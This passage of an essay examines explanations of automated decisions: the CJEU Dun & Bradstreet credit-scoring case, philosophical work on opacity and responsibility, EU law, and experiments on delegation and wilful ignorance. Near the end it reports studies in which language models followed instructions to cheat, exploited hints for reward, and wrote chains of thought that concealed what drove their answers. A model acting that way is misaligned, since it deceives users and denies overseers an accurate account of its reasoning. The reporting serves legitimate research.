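CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It went to court, claiming that a trade secret allowed it to tell her nothing more.

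A customer learns very little about why she was refused from her overall score and the weights behind it. Suppose an agency averages her points for age, address and sex, giving each equal weight. If her average is 6, she cannot tell whether she got 6 points for each, or 9, 8 and 1. In the second case, her score was lowered almost entirely by one fact about her.

In October 2019, a federal court ruled that the agency had not told CK enough. She asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying the agency had done its duty, although the agency had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK sued again, and in 2022 the administrative court in Vienna asked the CJEU what the agency had to disclose. The CJEU answered in February 2025.

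By then it was doubtful whether the little CK had learned was true. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, his opinion as Advocate General for the CJEU, Richard de la Tour (2024) describes a "manifest contradiction" between the information the agency gave CK, which showed a particularly high credit rating, and the profile it had actually generated, which found that she had no creditworthiness at all. If he is right, the agency's explanation was not faithful, because it did not report what had produced the refusal.

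The Vienna court therefore wanted CK to be able to check what the agency told her. An expert it appointed said she needed the data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, her own value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also said the agency should list, for comparison, the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. According to Richard de la Tour, the expert wanted at least 25 comparable cases that were not anonymised, which would have shown CK other customers' data.

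An agency that can supply a formula and a value for each factor probably isn't using a deep network. The opacity here was what Müller calls shallow.

### What the Court said

Under the main rule in the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used and how. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the Court called this a genuine right to an explanation. The Court reasoned from the purpose of the information, which is to let a person give her view on an automated decision and challenge it.

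Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* quotes the Court as saying that companies should find "simple ways" to tell people the rationale or the criteria behind a decision, and need not necessarily disclose the whole algorithm. With a deep network, the formula would be an unreadable list of weights. But even a short formula could confuse a customer who didn't know which numbers the agency had entered for her.

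The Court said it could be appropriate to make such a decision intelligible by giving the person a counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. It did not prescribe this for every case. Its main rule requires something closer to a reason explanation, since a customer who learns how the agency used her data learns what each fact counted for. A counterfactual can leave this unclear, as the example of April's bribe showed.

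A company that claims a trade secret must now give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that, like an Austrian provision, generally deny access when it would reveal a trade secret.

This procedure deals well with the suspicion that an explanation is false, because a judge can compare it with the real formula, but it does less to help the customer understand. The Vienna court had itself pointed out that if only a judge sees the details, the customer may be unable to check them or use them to challenge the decision. The CJEU let the Austrian court decide what CK would receive.

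CK addressed her demand to the agency, although the operator had turned her away. An earlier ruling by the Court, in the 2023 case of the German credit agency SCHUFA, supports her going to the agency. In Richard de la Tour's summary, a credit agency makes an automated decision when it automatically calculates how likely someone is to pay and another company "draws strongly" on the result in deciding whether to deal with her. Without this rule, an agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the operator could say that it didn't know how the score had been calculated.

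### Planning around a hidden rule

The Court's reasoning is about contesting a decision. The philosopher Bram Vaassen's *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) gives another reason for explaining decisions that applies even when there is nothing to contest.

He imagines a government that fills all its jobs with a system called GOV-1. Applicants complete a questionnaire, and GOV-1 chooses better candidates than any team of people or any other program could. It is unbiased, and people trust it. The government is accountable for GOV-1's mistakes, and anyone can ask for a new decision made without AI. The only thing missing is an explanation of how GOV-1 weighs the answers.

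A student who hopes to work for this government doesn't know whether to spend a year abroad or concentrate on her grades. She might give up her post in the student union to take an extra mathematics course, even though the post would have helped her more. She also can't decide sensibly how much time with friends or family to give up for her career, because she doesn't know what she would gain. Vaassen concludes that the system undermines her autonomy, by which he means her ability to shape her life according to her own goals.

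This follows almost directly from his definition of opacity, which says that a system is opaque to a person to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. He takes his idea of a cause from the philosopher James Woodward. Put simply, X causally explains Y if changing X while leaving the other causes alone goes together with a change in Y, or in the chance of Y. A person who cannot grasp what causes an outcome therefore doesn't know what to change to affect it.

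A causal explanation in this sense does not have to describe the inside of the system. Vaassen gives the example of an applicant who learns that her answers activated one numbered node in a network, which activated a second and inhibited a third. This may be true, but it doesn't help her. She needs to know which differences between applications reliably affect the result, and researchers can look for these by comparing inputs with outputs. Vaassen admits that such methods can mistake a correlation for a cause, and says that people have to test them in each setting where they want to use them.

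He then argues that a loss of autonomy reduces responsibility. To be responsible for an outcome, a person needs a reliable causal connection between her intention to reach or avoid it and what happens. The student intends to get a government job, but while she is guessing what GOV-1 rewards, her intention has less influence on whether she gets one. If she fails, it would be unfair to tell her she should have prepared better. Vaassen notes that Baum and colleagues make a similar argument about users such as Herbert.

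Vaassen thinks that a hiring committee with hidden criteria would threaten autonomy in the same way as opaque AI, so the objection that human recruiters are opaque too has little force here. He also demands no more explanation than committees often give, such as that an applicant's references were weak.

A harder objection is that a person can plan autonomously from a reasonable but false belief. If the student has good grounds for thinking that political science will help her, and studies it for that reason, she seems to be directing her own life, even if GOV-1 favors physicists. Vaassen replies by citing the philosopher John Christman, who doesn't think that rational beliefs have to be true. Even Christman denies that someone is autonomous if she acts on distorted information from a manipulator and would object to having formed her beliefs that way. But nobody manipulates the students in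 the GOV-1 case. Christman's exception fits CK's case better, if the agency really did tell her that her rating was high. The student probably loses some of her autonomy but not all of it, and how much she loses depends on how many other careers are open to her.

Vaassen also lists some drawbacks of telling people the criteria. If students knew that GOV-1 favours members of debating clubs, they would join for that reason alone, and membership would become a worse sign of skill. People who can afford an expensive university would benefit most from learning that it counts. And if experts may use only reasons that outsiders can follow, their decisions may get worse. The first drawback is smaller when a criterion is conduct that the company wants, such as paying bills on time, even if a customer does it only to improve her credit score.

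### A counterfactual in numbers

An invented example shows what a customer could learn from the sort of explanation the Court suggested. A credit agency gives each customer 47 points and adds 3 for each full year at her current address, up to five years. It deducts 6 for each late payment in the past two years and adds 8 if she lives in a district it considers low-risk. The operator requires at least 50 points. A customer who moved to a high-risk district a year ago and has one late payment on record gets 47 + 3 − 6 = 44, so the operator turns her down.

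| What is different | Calculation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47 + 3 − 6 + 0 | 44 | Refused |
| She made no late payment | 47 + 3 − 0 + 0 | 50 | Accepted |
| She has been at her address for three years | 47 + 9 − 6 + 0 | 50 | Accepted |
| Her district counts as low-risk | 47 + 3 − 6 + 8 | 52 | Accepted |
| She moves to a low-risk district | 47 + 0 − 6 + 8 | 49 | Refused |

The agency could truthfully tell her that she would have been accepted if her district had counted as low-risk. This compares two cases that differ only in the district, as Woodward's idea of a cause requires. But a faithful explanation can still mislead someone about what to do. If she took this one as advice and moved to a low-risk district, she would lose her points for the year at her old address and miss the threshold by one point.

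Programs that generate counterfactual explanations often look for the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Vaassen reports the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's objection that how small a change is depends on a person's circumstances. In the example, having no late payment adds 6 points, and so does spending two more years at the same address. Paying on time is easy for someone who forgot a bill but may be impossible for someone who has lost her job. Vaassen therefore wants people to receive several realistic options, though he leaves open whether this is practical.

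This customer's best option may be to stay at her current address. If she also pays on time for the next two years, the late payment will drop out of her record, she will have been at her address for three years, and her score will be 47 + 9 = 56. She can't learn this directly from the counterfactuals about the past, but she could work it out if she knew the rule, or the agency could work it out for her.

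CK might have gained less from such advice. The agency said it had used socio-demographic data, and the expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind a factor. If the refusal depended on facts like these, she would have learned from a faithful explanation that she could do little about it. That would still have been worth knowing, because she could then have challenged the use of those facts, or at least stopped blaming herself.

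### Who is owed an explanation

On this view of what a user has to know, the operator that refused CK may not have needed an explanation itself. If it knew how many customers with a given score fail to pay, it knew what risk it was avoiding, much as the radiologist knew how often his network was wrong.

Coeckelbergh thinks this leaves out half of what responsibility involves. People are responsible *for* what they do, but they are also responsible *to* the people it affects, whom he calls "responsibility patients". A banker who refuses credit on a system's advice and cannot say why fails in both responsibilities, because he doesn't know well enough what he is doing and cannot give the customer the reasons she can rightfully demand. He would owe her those reasons even if he knew enough for his own purposes.

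Coeckelbergh thinks that people have to give this answer. Technical methods for explaining a system's output are useful because they help an employee explain a decision to a customer. The employee doesn't have to recount everything that contributed to the score, because people usually explain only what the other person wants and needs to know. Coeckelbergh recommends asking those affected by a system what kind of explanation they want. If someone cannot ask for an explanation herself, others can demand one on her behalf.

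If CK could not have changed anything, this argument supports her demand better than Vaassen's does, because a person can want to know why someone turned her away even when the answer will not help her next time. It also explains why the agency's few words about weighting were not enough, since an answer has to address what she asked.

But not everyone who turns someone away owes that person a detailed explanation. A man who sells a bicycle to one buyer rather than another hardly has to justify his choice. Coeckelbergh himself says that we should probably not ask more of people who use AI than of anyone else. The duty to explain seems stronger in CK's case. A buyer who fails to get one bicycle can try another seller, but other phone companies and lenders may consult the same agency, so one unexplained score can lead to many refusals.

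It is also unclear who should answer CK. The operator dealt with her but may have received only a result, while the agency knew the reasons but wasn't the one refusing her a contract. Coeckelbergh's argument applies to developers as well as users, so both owe her some answer. The operator could answer her itself if it bought scores only from agencies that supply reasons with them.

### When an explanation shifts the blame

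Suppose the agency writes to its customer, "You would have been accepted if you had paid your March bill on time." This is true, but she would also have been accepted, despite the late payment, if the agency had not treated her district as high-risk. The letter presents the refusal as her doing because it leaves out how the agency treated her district.

Counterfactual explanations were first proposed to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better result in future. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) warn that when an explanation given after a decision, counterfactual or otherwise, makes a person look as if she is in control, it also makes her look responsible, whether or not she has any real control. Telling an applicant that she was refused a loan for lack of collateral does not give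 her the means to provide it.

Lima and colleagues add that a system's designers choose what its explanations contain. Designers who want to avoid blame can emphasise what the affected person did, or can present the system as an agent with its own reasons, so that people blame the system. They regard this as a form of the agency laundering that Rubel and colleagues described. They see a similar danger in American employment law, where a worker who alleges discriminatory treatment must prove it. If a company gives her explanations that seem to give her the means to do so, the task may look fair even though she neither controls nor understands the system.

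This prediction is plausible, but Lima and colleagues do not test it. Some of the research they cite found that people blame AI systems for harm whether or not the systems' decisions came with explanations. In one case, people blamed AI systems about as much as human judges for bail decisions. Other studies found that people misuse explanations, even when they have a background in AI. None of this directly shows that observers blame a refused customer more once she has received a counterfactual explanation. An experiment could test this by showing people the same refusal with and without the explanation.

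Vaassen's condition for responsibility supports the warning by Lima and colleagues that an explanation can make the customer seem more responsible than she is. Vaassen says that opacity reduces her responsibility for the result, which suggests that an explanation would restore it. But he requires a reliable connection between what a person intends and what happens, and information about missing collateral does not create one.

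The timing of the explanation also matters. A letter that arrives after the refusal can't make her responsible for it, though she may already have been partly responsible, since most people know that unpaid bills can harm their credit. The letter can make her more responsible for the next result. If she can afford to pay on time and doesn't, she has less excuse for being refused again. If her age or her district lowered her score, knowing this doesn't make her more responsible unless she can change it without undue hardship.

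The agency is still responsible for its own part even if the customer knew the rule and could have followed it. The agency decided that one late payment should lower a score by as much as two years at an address raise it, and that customers should be marked down because of where they live. The customer can fittingly ask the agency why. Kiener's example of the two assassins shows that one person's responsibility does not have to shrink because another person is responsible too.

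So the danger Lima and colleagues describe is a reason to improve explanations rather than withhold them. Without an explanation, a customer whose record contains someone else's unpaid bill may never discover the mistake, and people can still blame her for being a bad risk. A fair explanation would list the facts that lowered her score, including those she could do nothing about, and name who chose to count them. Lima and colleagues prefer models that people can understand from the start. They recommend that companies using after-the-fact explanations test them on the people who will receive them, and record the decisions behind a system from its commissioning onwards so that others can review them.

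### What EU law gives users and customers

In 2022, Vaassen thought European law would do little for someone in CK's position. He followed legal scholars who read the GDPR as granting only a vague right to information, and only when no person took part in the decision. The draft of the EU's AI Act that he discussed required companies to make high-risk systems transparent to their users, but gave the people affected little more than notice that a system was being used.

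The law has since given the customer somewhat more protection. The Court has recognised a right to an explanation under the GDPR, and the SCHUFA ruling makes it harder for a credit agency to avoid its legal obligations by leaving the final step to another company. Article 86 of the final AI Act, adopted in 2024, also gives affected persons a right to an explanation. The Act calls the organisation that uses a system its "deployer".

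| Provision | Whom it helps | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Users | Developers of high-risk systems must make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output, and supply instructions that cover accuracy and known limits |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Users | People must be able to oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, resisting the tendency to over-rely on it, and overriding or stopping it |
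| AI Act, Article 26 | Mainly users | Deployers must follow the instructions and give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it; they must also tell people when a listed high-risk system helps to decide about them |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected persons | Deployers must explain the system's role in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the main elements of that decision |
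| GDPR, Article 15 | Affected persons | Companies must give access to a person's data and, at least for automated decisions covered by Article 22, meaningful information about the logic involved |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Affected persons | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects are allowed only on certain grounds; where the ground is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision |

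The two GDPR articles have applied since 2018, so a customer refused today can rely on them. The duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including credit scoring, recruitment and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as many medical devices.

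It is less clear whether Article 86 is postponed too. The article is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties, and under the original timetable it would have applied from August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems on the Act's list, and it would be odd if a customer could demand an explanation from a company before the developer had to give that company what it needs to interpret the system's output. Until a court or the Commission settles the question, she would be unwise to rely on Article 86.

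Article 86 should matter most where a person makes the final decision. If Herbert worked in Europe and really weighed April's application himself, his company could argue that the decision was not solely automated and that the GDPR gave her no right to an explanation of the ranking. The SCHUFA ruling would help her if he drew strongly on the ranking, but she might struggle to prove that he did. Article 86 requires only that he based his decision on the system's output.

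For a customer like CK, the GDPR may remain the better route even after 2027. It covers automated decisions whether or not they use AI. The AI Act applies only to AI, so it may not cover an agency that adds up points under a rule its staff wrote. Article 86 of the AI Act also places the duty to explain on the deployer, the party using the system. An operator that buys scores could argue that the agency is the deployer, and the agency could reply that it did not decide whether to offer her a contract. The Court has already addressed this problem under the GDPR by treating the score itself as a decision.

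## People in experiments who hand a task to a machine

CK spent more than five years trying to find out what her credit rating was based on. In several recent experiments, by contrast, people could easily have learned what a system was doing or told it exactly what to do, and many did neither. These experiments raise the possibility that people sometimes prefer not to know, because they can then profit from a decision without having to look at how it comes about. According to the argument from opacity, however, a user cannot help her ignorance.

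### Rules, examples and a dial

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid 597 Americans to report ten die rolls. Each roll earned the reported number in cents. Everyone had the same rolls, which added up to 35, so a participant who reported truthfully earned 35 cents and one who claimed ten sixes earned 60.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to let a machine do it, and the researchers gave each of them one of three ways to instruct it:

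- **Explicit rules.** Participants entered what the machine should report for each number the die could show. To cheat, they had to enter a rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6".
- **Training data.** Participants chose one of three sets of example reports, which were always true, sometimes too high, or always six. The machine then adjusted its own reports to match the honesty of the examples.
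- **A vague goal.** Participants set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The machine converted the setting into a target between 35 and 60, and changed randomly chosen reports until they added up to it.

In a second experiment with 801 people, delegation was voluntary, and about half of those who could delegate did. Their results were close to those of the first experiment.

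| Who reported the rolls | What counted as honest | Honest participants | 95% confidence intervals in the two experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Every report is true | 95% | 90–98% and 93–99% |
| A machine with explicit rules | Every rule gives the true number | About 75% | 67–81% and 67–84% |
| A machine with training data | The examples are always true | About 50% | 43–60% and 37–58% |
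| A machine with a goal | The dial is at "maximize accuracy" | About 15% | 8–19% and 10–25% |

These shares are not perfectly comparable. Six of the dial's seven settings counted as cheating, so someone who chose a setting at random would have counted as honest one time in seven, or 14%. With the training data, it would have been one time in three. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the size of the reports, but careless settings would raise the reports too. Most participants were probably not careless, since they first saw a text and an animation that explained the dial. Still, the drop from 50% to 15% may be partly due to the number of settings.

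Participants may also have thought the researchers allowed them to maximize profit, because the dial had a setting for it. People who reported their own rolls were not given an explicit option to cheat.

### What the people at the dial knew

The machines in these two experiments were simple programs, not deep networks. But a participant who used the dial did not know which rolls the machine would misreport, or by how much, so it might seem that she didn't know what she was doing.

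She knew enough, though, because the reported number determined the payment, so the machine could raise her earnings only by making false reports. Asking for maximum profit meant asking for false reports, whichever rolls the machine changed. In the same way, Pistorius could be guilty of murder without knowing who was behind the door. The argument from opacity fails here because its second premise is false. Whether she asked for a lie does not depend on how the machine arrived at its reports.

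The training data was easier to misunderstand, because each set showed ten rolls but only five reports. Köbis and colleagues therefore asked a separate group what a machine trained on each set would do, and for every set the most common answer was right. Some participants may have been mistaken, but probably not enough to explain why half chose sets with false reports.

It is harder to say what people knew when they chose a setting in the middle of the dial. Someone who moved it one notch towards profit may have thought she was asking the machine to look after her interests wherever the rules left room. The rules left no room, and the labels contrasted profit with accuracy. But in another version of the experiment, the labels ran from not prioritizing profit at all to fully prioritizing it, and the results were similar. A participant in a hurry could have missed that this meant false reports.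 She could also have worked it out in a moment, so her ignorance was avoidable. (It can be much harder to foresee what an AI agent will do with a vague goal outside the laboratory.)

Köbis and colleagues think the dial and the training data made cheating easier because people could get the money without spelling out the lie, and so without having to see themselves as dishonest. If so, the participants were doing on a small scale what organisations do when they use a system to avoid blame. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, then added, "But if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

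Other results fit this explanation less well. Köbis and colleagues had predicted that more people would delegate if they could use training data or the dial, but about half delegated regardless of the method offered. So people took advantage of a vague method when they had one but did not seek it out. When participants wrote instructions in their own words, which can be as vague as a dial, only about 25% said they had asked for any cheating, about the same as with explicit rules. Independent raters put the figure at 40%, so some people may have hinted at more than they admitted.

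The researchers also asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, and found no clear pattern in the answers. The experiment therefore shows that people request more cheating with some methods than with others, but not that a vague method eases their conscience. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), a theoretical paper that discusses the result, does not test this explanation either, because it assumes that delegating does not change how people feel about acting immorally. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment.

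### An agent who can refuse

Köbis and colleagues used written instructions to compare machines with people. Each of 390 participants wrote one instruction for a person and one for a language model. Another 975 people acted as agents and earned a bonus for each report that matched what the writer had wanted.

The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare their income. They owed a 35% tax on it, which went to the Red Cross, so someone who earned a dollar and declared nothing kept 35 cents owed to the charity. Lying about a die roll had cost only the researchers money, but lying about income took money from a cause that most participants said they supported.

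On average, participants wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%. This difference is small, and the die-roll task showed no significant difference, so people do not seem to ask for much more cheating from machines than from each other. But human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing could cost them their bonus. Language models carried out about 95% of these instructions in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

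The models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Köbis and colleagues reduced the cheating by adding a warning. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on false reports at the end of the user's own message, but someone who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one.

In Beckers's definition, a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome grows with the difference she thinks her action makes to its probability. By that measure, delegating a lie to an obedient machine can leave her *more* responsible than delegating it to a colleague. She can expect that a colleague may refuse, and if he obeys, he is to blame too. With an obedient machine, her instruction nearly decides whether the lie is told. The participants had watched a video in which the machine followed an instruction to cheat.

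### Explanations people chose not to see

Unlike the people at the dial, participants in Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026) could choose whether to see an explanation. They acted as loan officers for a private American lender and made decisions about real loans of $10,000. Chan's registered design, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), called for 2,500 participants in the main experiment. Each would consider two borrowers, one of whom an AI had rated as a high risk. The participant could follow the AI and approve only one loan, or override it and approve both.

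In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, some participants received a fixed bonus, while others earned more if borrowers repaid their loans. About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's predictions, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. Those whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to want the prediction and less likely to want the explanation.

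The difference was clearest when participants knew that the explanation might concern race and gender. In one version that drew attention to fairness, those with a stake in repayment were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. The difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with an arbitrary detail (in his registered design, whether a phone number was odd or even). It also shrank when he presented the explanation as purely financial.

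So people with money at stake avoided explanations mainly when they had reason to suspect that the AI was unfair. If they did suspect it, they can be accountable for risking discrimination, as Herbert was, even though they never learned whether the AI had penalized a borrower for her race.

But most people who skipped the explanation probably had some other reason, since more than half of all participants skipped it and the two bonus groups differed by only about 10 points. Some may have been in a hurry or may not have cared.

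Another reason, suggested by Chan's second experiment, is that people don't always see how an explanation would help them. An AI had labelled a loan "high risk", perhaps because the borrower had not worked for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason, the label was probably wrong. Yet participants now offered 25.6% less for it. Their offers rose, by 23.7%, only after someone had taken them through this reasoning.

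This is a problem for Baum and colleagues' hope that a recruiter will compare a system's reasons with his own knowledge. He may fail to ask for the reasons just when they would help him most, with no wish to avoid anything. (The doctors who made little use of explanations had no obvious motive to avoid them either.)

### Older experiments on not wanting to know

Psychologists use the term wilful ignorance for deliberately avoiding information about the consequences of one's actions. Big Think describes the standard experiment, in which a participant chooses either $5 each for herself and a stranger, or $6 for herself and $1 for the stranger. In another version, she doesn't know what the stranger will get unless she asks. She can take the $6 without asking and tell herself that it may have done no harm.

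Vu and colleagues combined the results of 22 such studies with more than 6,000 participants. When people were told the consequences, 55% chose the generous option, Vu writes in an article for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. When people had to decide whether to find out, 40% chose not to, and the share of generous choices fell to 39%. The researchers think ignorance lets people feel less like a bad person, according to Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*.

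This fits what Chan found, but little research of this kind involves AI. *Do People Willfully Ignore Decision Support?* reports an experiment in which people could use computer advice on a difficult puzzle. They did not avoid advice that might have shown their first choice to be wrong, but they seemed to avoid information that could have tempted them to act selfishly, so that they would behave better.

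People also avoid information for reasons unrelated to morality, so the fact that someone declined to look does not show why. American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU study* describes research by Yaniv Shani and Marcel Zeelenberg, who argue that people often put off learning something because they fear how it will make them feel.

### When avoidable ignorance excuses

Ignorance usually doesn't excuse a user who chose not to open an explanation. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, shows why with two examples. A driver whose drink someone secretly drugged is not to blame if he then kills a pedestrian, but a driver who chose to get drunk is, even if he had no control of the car when it happened, because he could foresee the danger when he started drinking. A loan officer who suspects bias and leaves the explanation closed is like the second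 driver, and may be indirectly responsible for the discrimination.

Even Zimmerman, Rosen and Levy, who think ignorance nearly always excuses, can accept this, because the officer may know she ought to look at the explanation when she decides not to. If she skipped it without thinking, they would excuse her. FitzPatrick would ask whether she could reasonably have been expected to look. It seems she could, since a stranger's loan was at stake and the explanation was easily available.

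She might reply that looking would have made no difference. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of Chan's paper, says that people who learned that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk score were 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%, more likely to treat the two borrowers equally. That implies an increase from about 18% to 26%. Most people still followed the AI when they knew about the bias, and she might have too.

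This reply doesn't help her much. If she would have approved both loans had she known, her decision not to look deprived the borrower of a loan. If she would have followed the AI anyway, she can't claim she did wrong only out of ignorance. The average may also understate how much the information would affect the people who avoid it. *Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* studied what people in a laboratory and in university canteens ate after learning about intensive farming. Those who had preferred to avoid the information responded to it especially strongly, though the effect vanished within two weeks.

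Other people do not seem to accept the excuse either. In *A framework for blaming willful ignorance*, Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan review how people blame someone who chose not to know. The paper explains this blame by what people infer about what the person knew, what would have happened if she had chosen otherwise, and what she is like. An observer might conclude that the loan officer suspected the bias, that the borrower would have got the loan if the officer had looked, and that the officer cares more about her bonus than about fairness.

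Chan let participants act on such judgments by paying a cent for each dollar they took from another participant's bonus. According to Altiorem, participants took more from people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender had affected the rating. This is evidence about whom people blame, but they may blame someone who doesn't deserve it, for example by seeing a guilty motive in a person who was only tired.

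Avoidable ignorance can still excuse a user if she had no good reason to look. An officer who believes an explanation contains only financial details has much less reason to open it than one who knows it may show discrimination. Someone who has learned that a system's explanations are often false may reasonably rely on a measured error rate instead. The effort required also matters, since reading one explanation is easy but reading a hundred by that afternoon may be more than anyone can fairly demand.

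A good purpose can also justify ignorance. A loan officer might ask not to see borrowers' race so that it can't influence her. But this would not justify avoiding the question of whether the AI had used race, because her ignorance of a borrower's race does not remove a bias already in the score.

If a lender's employee failed to see why an explanation would be useful, like the participants in Chan's second experiment, whether that excuses her depends partly on her training. A lender that gives its staff explanations but never teaches them how to use them may be more to blame than the staff.

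### Feeling responsible and being responsible

People can feel more responsible than they are, or less. Kiener's lorry driver will probably feel terrible although he isn't to blame, and someone who sets a dial to maximum profit may wrongly feel innocent. Such feelings are at most evidence of whether a person meets the control and epistemic conditions.

Khomkhunsorn thinks these feelings are a greater danger of AI than a lack of anyone to blame. People who rely too much on a system may stop seeing its results as their own. The engineer Mary Cummings called this distance a "moral buffer". The buffer wouldn't excuse them, but it would make them less likely to explain themselves to the people they had harmed, or to take more care next time.

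In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) measured such feelings. In their simulation, 274 people oversaw a delivery drone by watching ten short videos in which it got into trouble. After each video, six possible actions appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI blocked actions as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the first nine rounds, the right action was always available. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever participants did.

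Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone". Those with only one option felt less responsible than the rest, but ratings did not differ significantly between those with two, four or six. Participants with one option also reported less causal influence on the crash and less knowledge, which Faas and colleagues measured by asking whether they could have foreseen the crash and understood why it happened. They decided faster and more accurately than the others, but reducing the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy.

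In the last round, nobody could have prevented the crash. A participant who picked the safest-looking of six options had no more power to save the drone than someone with one option. If she felt responsible for the crash, she was probably mistaken, though understandably, since she didn't know that every choice would fail.

Participants who could choose between actions had more to answer for in one respect, because they could be asked why they chose one over another. They gave sensible reasons, such as that the drone's camera had broken. Participants with one option could only say that the AI had given them no other. They could have refused it, but that would not have saved the drone either, and participants rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions.

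Faas and colleagues conclude that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, because participants held it and its developer about equally responsible. That may read too much into the answers. People also say that ice was responsible for a car crash when they mean only that it caused the crash. A rating of the statement "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone" doesn't show whether participants meant moral responsibility or only causation.

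The experiment also doesn't show how opacity affects people's sense of responsibility, because Faas and colleagues varied how many actions people could choose from, not how much they could learn about the AI's reasons. The people with one option may have felt that they knew less because they had less need to work out what was wrong with the drone. If so, taking away someone's control can also reduce her knowledge, even when she has the same information. The participants were mostly inexperienced, and the crash had no real consequences. A professional with years of training, or one who had seen a real drone hit someone, might feel differently.

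Researchers could separate the two effects by giving some people one option and others several, then explaining the AI's choices to half of each group. If explanations made people feel more responsible even when they had only one option, that would be concerning, because an employer could more easily persuade them to accept undeserved blame for a decision they understood better but still could not control.

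## A chatbot user who is given a reason

Many people in Chan's experiment skipped an explanation they could have opened, and CK spent more than five years asking for one. A chatbot user often gets an explanation without asking. Suppose a woman who manages her father's savings is considering investing some of them in an AI company. She asks a chatbot how likely AI share prices are to collapse. It puts the risk at 20% and adds that revenues are growing and that the largest firms can afford their losses.

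If these considerations produced the 20%, the woman has roughly the kind of explanation that Baum and colleagues wanted for Herbert. But they required a reason explanation to be true of the system. A language model writes explanations as it writes all its text, by predicting what is likely to come next, and this process doesn't guarantee that the explanation accurately describes how the model arrived at the figure.

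### Planting a hint

Researchers can't easily tell from a model's internals whether its explanation is faithful, so they usually test it by looking at the model's behavior. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The study used multiple-choice questions from two standard tests and six types of hint. It tested reasoning models, which write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.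 In a further experiment, models learned in training to exploit hints for a reward, but their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that it came from an answer key someone had obtained without permission. The hinted answer was always wrong. The models switched to it in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. They acknowledged the stolen answer key most often (79.4%) and their own supposed earlier answer least often (35.5%).

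DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier result. Young attributes the increase partly to more explicit hints. The score also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. For the professor hint, accepting any chain of thought with a phrase such as "the professor believes" gave 97.3%, while a stricter judge, which checked whether the reasoning relied on the hint, gave 53.9%. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often gave no sign that the professor's opinion had determined their answer, which a user would need to know.

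Users may not see the chain of thought. Young's keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. The hint appeared in 93% of one OpenAI model's chains of thought and in none of its answers.

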